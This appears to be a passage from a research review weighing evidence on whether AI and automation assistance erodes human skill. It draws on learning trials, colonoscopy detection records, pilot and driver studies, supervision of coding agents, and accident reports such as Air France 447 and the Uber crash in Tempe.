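*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite effect. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI they liked. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without AI answered 56.3% of questions correctly, and those with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, with an interval from about 0.6 to 9.6. Students with AI were also more likely to cheat on the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain about a third of the first gain.

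The results may differ from those at the Turkish school because the students delegated different work. At the Turkish school, the practice problems closely matched the exam, so pupils who had the AI solve them skipped the practice they needed. At Middlebury, students handed over some of the writing and spent more time reading and searching, which was better preparation for a multiple-choice test. The time limit also mattered, because students had little to gain by finishing early, and those with AI worked for about as long as the others. Contractor and Reyes warn that many students use AI to save time in ordinary coursework, so their result does not imply that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

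About a third of the students who used AI mostly had it do the work for them. A week later, even these students did no worse than those who had worked without AI. Their essays had been much better with AI, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote without it.

The table shows the main results on a common scale. The intervals for the school, the programmers and the undergraduates are approximations calculated from published standard errors and *p*-values.

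| Task and program | Delay before the test | Effect on unaided score, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, unrestricted tutor | None | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.04) |
| School mathematics, guarded tutor | None | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.08) |
| New programming library | None | −0.74 (−1.30 to −0.18) |
| Fractions, with screening | None | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading comprehension | None | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |
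| Unfamiliar subject, undergraduates | None | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.52) |
| The same undergraduates | One week | 0.27 (0.03 to 0.51) |

Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and calculated an overall average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the gains came from AI designed to teach or from teacher-led lessons, so the average is a poor guide to the effects of programs that people adopt to get work done.

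Results on retention also conflict. André Barcaui (2025) tested undergraduates 45 days after they had studied, and Liu and colleagues cite the trial as showing a lasting loss after AI-assisted coursework. Contractor and Reyes cite two trials with gains of 0.41 standard deviations, one in writing cover letters, measured a day later, and one in modifying code, measured a week later.

### Longer periods and established skills

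The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months and compared changes in their results as they took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. This fits the models, in which skill declines slowly while assisted work remains good. But the pupils chose when to start using AI, and any who started because they were losing interest in school would probably have done worse anyway.

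Evidence that harm builds up over time is inconsistent. A meta-analysis of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable link between how long people used AI and how much it affected their results.

In surgical training, guidance seems to have helped people perform without it. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's movements would follow. They stayed ahead of a control group in three unguided sessions and did better on six key measures at the end. The trainees still did the stitching themselves, so they delegated very little of the task.

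Most trials with working professionals have not measured the loss of an existing skill. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. They had no earlier data science skill to lose. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant. Their pupils felt less motivated, and pupils of the weaker teachers also scored lower in final exams. The reported results are about the pupils, so they don't show how well the teachers could have taught without the assistant.

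*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes a much-cited study in which 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months while their brain activity was measured by EEG, which records electrical signals through the scalp. Those using a language model were worse at recalling quotations immediately afterwards and showed less connectivity between brain signals during the task. Only 18 people took part in a later session in which they switched conditions. People have less to do when a program writes for them, so weaker brain activity while they use it is not evidence of lasting damage.

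Most of these trials last minutes or weeks and test people who are learning something new, so lower scores mean they learned less, which is never-skilling. A trial of skill erosion would start with people who are already good at a task, test them unaided, give a random half the program for months, and test everyone unaided again. None of the trials described here did this. The colonoscopy study that Sánchez found tested experienced doctors, but it was not randomised. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) observed in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that little research had examined how AI assistants affect their users' cognitive skills, and for experts that is still largely true.

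In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that existing data cannot show how AI affects skill across whole populations. Companies' records show how people use AI but not what they can do without it, while experiments measure unaided ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their skill, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work.

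### How fast unused skills fade

The 53-study meta-analysis that Krakauer relies on, published by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, estimated how fast people lose a skill when they stop using it. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse on average than they had before the break. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started in the middle of the group would end up below about 92% of the group's original scores.

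In the meta-analysis, cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and skill at tasks that demand accuracy faded faster than skill at tasks that demand speed. Reading scans and reviewing contracts are cognitive tasks that demand accuracy, so they are among the more vulnerable skills. But the meta-analysis covers people who had stopped using their skills altogether, so it can't show how much more slowly a radiologist's skill fades while she works with a program.

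### Measured rates and the rates in the models

In Caosun and Aral's model, the constant *κ* sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. In the worked case *κ* is 0.3 a year, so a worker who delegates everything loses 26% of her skill in the first year. Contractor and Reyes's students without AI got 30.6% correct before studying, 56.3% afterwards and 49.5% a week later. They lost about 26% of their gain in that week, so they forgot about 52 times as fast as the worker in the model.

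That figure is far too high for skill built over a career. People forget new facts quickly at first and more slowly later, and the second test used different questions. But it still casts doubt on the assumption that people learn and forget at the same speed. The students made their gain in about half an hour, and even at their initial rate of forgetting, they would have taken more than two weeks to lose half of it.

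Arthur and colleagues' result is closer to what the model needs, but converting it to *κ* requires knowing how much skill varies between people. Suppose the loss of 1.4 standard deviations took exactly a year. If one standard deviation is 10% of average skill, people lost 14%, and *κ* is about 0.15. If it is 30%, they lost 42%, and *κ* is about 0.54. With the worked case's other numbers, steady-state losses occur when the program's output, *α*, is between 0.6 and 1.4 if *κ* is 0.15, but only between 0.84 and 1.16 if *κ* is 0.54. Across this plausible range of *κ*, the width of the band changes by a factor of about 2.5.

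The trials give more evidence on how much people learn while they delegate, which the earlier section called *ℓ*, the value of a delegated hour relative to an unaided one. Caosun and Aral set it at zero, and in Cai's model people learn at 25% of normal speed while they use AI. Cai reads a school trial as showing that pupils with ChatGPT learned 83% as much as others, which matches the 17% drop in exam scores in Turkey. But an exam score includes what pupils knew before the session. If half of the average score came from earlier lessons, a 17% drop in the score is a 34% drop in what they learned that day.

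The estimate of how much people learn from delegated work also depends on how much they delegated. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with AI scored about three quarters as high on the quiz as those without it. Suppose the quiz measured only what they had learned in the session. Then a delegated hour taught them 75% as much as an unaided one if they delegated everything, 50% as much if they delegated half the work, and nothing if they delegated a quarter. The trial did not measure the share delegated in this sense. At Middlebury, students with AI gained about 26% more than the others, so delegation seems to have taught them more than the work it replaced.

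In the worked case, the steady-state loss disappears once *ℓ* is above one fifth. Most of these readings are higher than that, which is evidence against a loss in that case. But they all come from people acquiring knowledge, and correcting a program's work might maintain an expert's skill much better or much worse than it teaches a beginner.

Several other quantities have no usable estimate. One is how quickly people delegate more when their results fall behind a program's, which matters in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The trials gave people a program and then took it away, so they don't show how delegation changes as skill falls. Skipped fraction problems may reflect the temptation in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but no pay was at stake, so we can't use them to measure how much someone values an easy payoff. Evidence on the value of skill in delegated work, *β*, is only indirect. For example,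 advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more hidden defects than beginners did.

The speed of relearning is also unknown. Liu and colleagues' participants did only three problems after losing the AI, and might have returned to normal by a tenth if they had continued. The models by Lambiotte and by Park and colleagues both depend on that speed. Measuring it would take a trial that keeps testing people as they practise without the program.

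## What records of deployed systems show

Records of ordinary work cover experts doing their own jobs, sometimes over years. They come closer than the trials in the last section to showing what happens when experienced professionals use a program for months and then lose it, which none of those trials tested. But other things often changed when the program was introduced, and few of the studies included a group that worked without it.

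### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. The higher it is, the better her examinations tend to protect patients from bowel cancer. AI programs can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

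*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI program in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The program switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
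|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors working without it detected adenomas less often than before, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection was also lower when they used AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits, because doctors who worked unaided in those trials may have got worse through using AI on other patients. But something unrelated to AI could have produced the same pattern by lowering detection whether or not doctors used AI.

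The patients differed between the two periods. More of them were men in the second period, and men tend to have more adenomas, but the median age was 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over or under 60 barely changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

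Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors may miss more. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for other patients. Their count leaves out screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less. Data on how long the doctors spent looking at each bowel would help, but the researchers had none.

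Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and a rough calculation supports him. The doctors used AI in 53% of examinations. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who delegates that share of her work for three months loses about 4% of her skill when *κ* is 0.3 a year. Detection fell by 21%, which would require a *κ* of about 2. A fall of 1.6 points, the lower end of the interval, would require a *κ* of about 0.45, which is more believable. The doctors also had plenty of practice, since they did 648 examinations without AI in the second period.

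A change of habit is more plausible. A doctor who gets used to waiting for marks on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without them. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that suggested doctors may look around less when a detection program is running. If doctors carried this habit over to days without AI, it would be a lapse of attention, which might be quick to reverse.

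Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors redirect their effort when a program takes over part of a task. They might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The Polish records cannot confirm this. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed were probably mostly less advanced.

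The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. The women therefore account for about two thirds of the drop in detections, though they did only about a quarter of the examinations. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

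To show that AI caused the fall, researchers would have to give the program to some centres at random, make the others wait, and compare unaided detection in the two groups. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for randomised trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. An odds ratio below 1 means they found polyps less often after using AI than before.

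| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group lost a measurable amount of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) but allows a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced doctors' overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mainly because those with higher initial rates did most of the examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept her original rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

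Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once AI is gone. Such fading would fit a habit better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding them. The less experienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline. A control group that never used AI would have shown how much they would have improved without it.

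A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues report that unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East object that doctors found far more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In its *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and argues that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. If so, these differences could also have hidden a loss of skill.

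AI can be assigned at random on a large scale. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 US veterans' hospitals that received detection devices with 97 controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the hospitals with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the others. This is good evidence that AI helps doctors find more adenomas in routine work, although the Polish figures might suggest otherwise.

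The study can't show what happened to doctors' unaided skill, because the hospitals did not record whether the device was on during each examination. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about relying on it too much. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy devices for all its hospitals, which will leave none without AI for comparison. It could still test for lost skill by switching the devices off on random days.

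Attention can also change within a single day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that doctors in Montreal using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three examinations of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the figures were 39.4% and 40.9%. The proposed explanation is that doctors tire of the alerts and stop responding to them, which would mean they rely on the program too little rather than too much. A firmer test would assign patients to times of day at random, which this study did not do, and would also record how doctors responded to each alert.

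### A year with a treatment-planning program

Detection rates show little about how people change the way they work. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year observing and interviewing 42 people in a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the pattern of radiation for each patient.

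Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When a couple of dosimetrists then made a plan without AI at a workshop, they took longer than they used to.

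Less exploration followed by slower unaided work is what one would expect if reduced effort leads to lost skill. However, the evidence for lost skill is mostly people's own impressions, and Ehsan and colleagues describe the workshop exercise as informal. They also changed the system during the year by adding a display of who had made each decision and why. A proper test would time dosimetrists on comparable cases before the program arrived and again a year later. It would also delay the program by a year at some of the five sites, chosen at random.

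The interviews are more useful for showing that some people noticed the problem, unlike the pupils in the Turkish trial. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." But people who noticed the problem could not necessarily act on it. When a physicist argued for time to practise planning by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." This is the same conflict of interest as in Caosun and Aral's augmentation trap.

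Staff also trusted the AI more on routine cases, and one senior doctor described ignoring its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes had a false sense of security even with complex cases.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

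Park and colleagues think this supports their model, in which people lose the skills they delegate most. But hand-flying skills can also fade. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

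The two results are compatible, because a pilot can fly well enough to be judged competent and still be less precise than a colleague who lands every day. Together, the results suggest that pilots retain basic aircraft-control skills for a long time but need more practice to maintain precision and navigation skills.

Neither study shows how much of this is due to automation. Casner and colleagues did not know how well their pilots had once navigated, so some may never have been good at it. Long-haul pilots would land less often than short-haul pilots even without an autopilot, because their flights are longer, and the two groups may also differ in other ways. To measure the effect of automation, an airline could have a random half of its pilots fly and navigate by hand more often, and test all its pilots in a simulator before the change and a year or two after it.

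Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Brief lapses of attention may lead to a loss of skill because a pilot who stops following what the computer is doing also stops rehearsing the navigation in her head. Pilots who find navigation difficult may also be quicker to let their minds wander, which would produce the same correlation.

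### Drivers

Partial automation controls a car's speed and keeps it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film drivers as they got used to the automation. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) describe the study in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*.

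Ten volunteers drove a Volvo with both speed control and lane centring for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement when using both features as at the start. Once used to lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

These records show drivers' attention changing over weeks, a period that laboratory studies of complacency rarely cover. They do not show whether the volunteers became worse drivers. Some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to a new car and forgetting the cameras. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on, and may do so on quiet roads where looking away is less dangerous. A better study would give a random half of drivers the same car with the automation disabled and compare both groups on similar roads.

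Even then, less attention would not necessarily mean more danger, because a driver who looks away more often might still notice every hazard in time. To assess the danger, researchers would need to measure how quickly drivers respond when the automation makes a mistake.

In a later study by the Institute, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. The car warned them when it detected too little steering input. Over time they let fewer warnings escalate, so a record of warnings alone would have made them look more attentive. But they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings. They seem to have learned how much they had to do to keep the warnings from escalating.

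### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a long series of actions, such as editing files and running code, and may ask its user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports records of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

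Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The second approach can be sensible if the agent rarely makes mistakes and its changes are easy to undo.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are less optimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They describe "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that supervision needs. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They base their argument on other people's research, much of which is not about agents.

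Anthropic's figures fit both accounts. A user who approves every permission request without reading it gives up no oversight by turning the requests off. A rise in interruptions doesn't show greater vigilance either, because a new user can stop a bad action by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption.

Suppose 12 turns in every 100 go wrong. A new user stops ten of them, five by refusing permission and five by interrupting. An experienced user who approves everything automatically stops nine, all by interrupting. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but stops fewer mistakes. If only nine turns had gone wrong, those nine interruptions would have stopped every mistake.

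The records therefore don't show how many mistakes each user failed to stop. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks from new users, and they may be a different group of people, since those who had bad results may have given up. To distinguish complacency from better-targeted supervision, a company could randomly assign willing users to approve each action or only to monitor, plant harmless errors in some sessions, and compare how many each group catches as it gains experience. Experience with agents may not be enough by itself to help users catch errors, since it made no measurable difference in *Looks Fine to Me*.

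### Young workers on the payroll

If programs take over junior work, some people may never get the jobs in which they would have learned to do that work. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs of this in US payroll records, and Catrinescu reports their 2026 results. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and grew by 10% in the least exposed. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

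Several details suggest that AI contributed to the decline in young workers' employment. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate work, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist with work. Young workers' employment also fell most in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, the kind language models learn most easily.

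The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy, and says there is not yet enough evidence to attribute it to generative AI or remote work. The OECD finds that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". These judgements are mostly about youth employment as a whole, so AI could still have a larger effect in a few occupations. The International Labour Organization estimates that only 6.1% of young workers are in occupations highly susceptible to disruption by AI.

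The timing also makes AI's effect hard to isolate. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, interest rates were rising fast and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Many of the most exposed young workers are programmers, whom these changes would have affected anyway. The lack of a gap among experienced workers does not rule out a slowdown as the cause, because slowdowns often affect new recruits first, as companies can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. A general slowdown less easily explains why jobs that AI automates did worse than jobs it assists, unless the two groups also differed in how much they had over-hired.

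Recent hiring data are mixed. Catrinescu reports that Indeed carried 7.5% fewer US advertisements for entry-level jobs in May 2026 than a year earlier, and 14.7% more for senior jobs. But in a spring survey, employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, after planning a 2.4% cut the previous autumn.

To isolate the effect of AI on junior hiring, researchers would need similar firms that got the same program at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. They could then check whether firms cut junior hiring after getting the program more than firms still waiting for it did over the same period. This would still measure jobs rather than skill, because a graduate who doesn't get a junior programming job may learn just as much elsewhere, and one who does may have a program doing most of the tasks she would have learned from.

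## Accidents, case studies and surveys

Accident investigators can sometimes use recorders, vehicle logs and interviews to establish to the second what a person was looking at when a program failed, which payroll data and detection rates can't show. But they study only cases that ended badly, and they have to judge afterwards what a better-prepared person would have done.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

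Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

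The co-pilots were alert before the disconnection. They had just changed course, probably to avoid bad weather, and were dealing with turbulence. After the disconnection they had too much to attend to. The pilot flying was struggling to keep the wings level, while his colleague read out failure messages, none of which identified the airspeed problem. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it.

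Part of what followed resembles automation bias. The flight director, a display that shows a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and sometimes showed a command to raise the nose. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed it and doubted the stall warning as a result.

The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in basic training and one or two simulator sessions. The BEA lists the lack of high-altitude training among the factors behind the accident. It does not list complacency or the loss of a skill, so the case is closer to never-skilling than to skill erosion.

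The BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Yet these crews' aircraft did not stray far from their flight paths. These omissions therefore can't explain the Air France 447 crash by themselves, though an investigator who studied only that flight might have thought they did.

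### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying was training as a captain on the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft started to climb, because it was below the altitude set in the system. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which switched the automatic throttle to a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed was correct at 137 knots, but falling. By about 90 feet it had dropped to 110 knots,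 too slow for the aircraft to climb away.

Nothing had broken, and Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed". All three pilots told investigators they believed the throttle should have come on by itself and held the speed. They were relying on a feature they misunderstood, so a more reliable throttle would not have helped.

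The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, the airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and the pilot flying "was experienced but lacked critical flying skills". The Board thought that if he had flown the 777 by hand more in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. That is an informed judgement, but nobody had measured his hand-flying over the years, so the finding can't show whether he had lost the skill or never built it on this aircraft.

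The NTSB's formal statement of cause for the Asiana 214 accident names the crew's mismanaged descent and inadequate monitoring, among other failures, and lists the complexity of the automatic systems as a contributing factor. It does not mention complacency or skill loss. AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* reports that Boeing disputed the NTSB's view of the company's system.

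### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's report on the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's self-driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. It could not classify her or predict her path, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised a bicycle moving into the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

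An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such failures. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 98 metres in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

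This accident was a failure of attention, and nothing in the findings suggests that the operator had lost the ability to brake. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. This is the only one of the three accidents in which complacency appears in the official finding of cause.

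Accident reports alone cannot show how much automation raises the risk of an accident, however many are collected. Suppose 80% of pilots who crash rarely fly by hand. If 80% of all pilots rarely fly by hand, those pilots are no more likely to crash than the rest. If only 40% do, they are six times as likely to crash. Accident reports supply the percentage for pilots who crash but not for all pilots, and they leave out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

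### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Saying that an operator missed a failure because she was complacent may only restate that she missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of this problem in *Human factors and folk models*. They argued that the word replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into things that researchers can measure. This makes the explanation hard to prove wrong and easy to stretch to situations it was never meant to cover.

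Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, makes the same complaint about Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which links complacency to attention and to a loss of "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is going on around her. He draws on John Flach's earlier warning that such explanations are circular. Investigators infer from a pilot's wrong response that she had lost awareness, then cite the lost awareness as the cause of that response.

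Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring attention separately from the error. In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from performance and test predictions about each. The eye-tracking experiment by Onnasch and colleagues did this for monitoring, by recording how often students looked at the gauges whether or not they missed a fault. But this measurement doesn't show how often the students should have looked. To judge that, researchers need a standard of adequate checking, as Moray and Inagaki argued.

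The three accidents differ in how well they meet this test. In Tempe, investigators knew that the operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip, and they could have established this even if there had been no collision. The standard was also clear, because her job was to watch the road. At San Francisco, the evidence that the pilots relied on automation came partly from their statements and partly from the lapse that this reliance was supposed to explain. For Air France 447, calling the co-pilots complacent would add nothing to the record of what they did.

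Knowing that someone was inattentive does not explain why. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts that the operator's vigilance had lapsed but calls this inevitable after 72 routine runs of the same route. He objects that the term "automation complacency" blames her state of mind, and that the Board treated Uber's part as merely contributing. His criticism of how the Board ranked the causes is fair, but the Board used the term to describe a risk that Uber should have managed, which is close to what Green wants.

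The term "skill erosion" can also be applied to cases where people were never trained in the skill. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) write that lost skill was a key reason for air crashes, citing an analysis of Air France 447. But the BEA described training that the co-pilots had never had. The paper's own case study gives much better evidence of people losing a skill.

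### An accounting firm that removed its software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found the case by chance while interviewing staff about automation in general at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task their software used to do.

The task was to record how clients' buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In the firm's country, a company can report a different loss of value for tax than in its accounts, and accountants have to track the difference from year to year. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mainly by doing the work.

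In 2008 the firm bought a program that took over most of it. The accountants entered the purchase prices and chose a method, and the program produced a finished report that looked just like the tax office's form. The program rarely made mistakes, and its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The tax office had often queried the firm's reports, but now it hardly ever did.

The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped examining them. When the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested. The program could show how it had reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. "It worked!" one of them told the researchers, explaining why she had seen no danger.

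The firm's managers had foreseen part of the problem and appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others. But because results were good, they did not make the outside courses compulsory for the rest or test anyone's knowledge. One accountant recalled that she often stopped listening in the internal sessions because the program already handled everything.

In 2015 the managers decided to move all accounting to one new system, which had no functions for this task. The accountant who had kept up her colleagues' knowledge disliked the decision and left soon after. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had entered the differences between the accounting and tax figures. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed. The firm had to call in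 consultants from the program's supplier to find and correct the errors.

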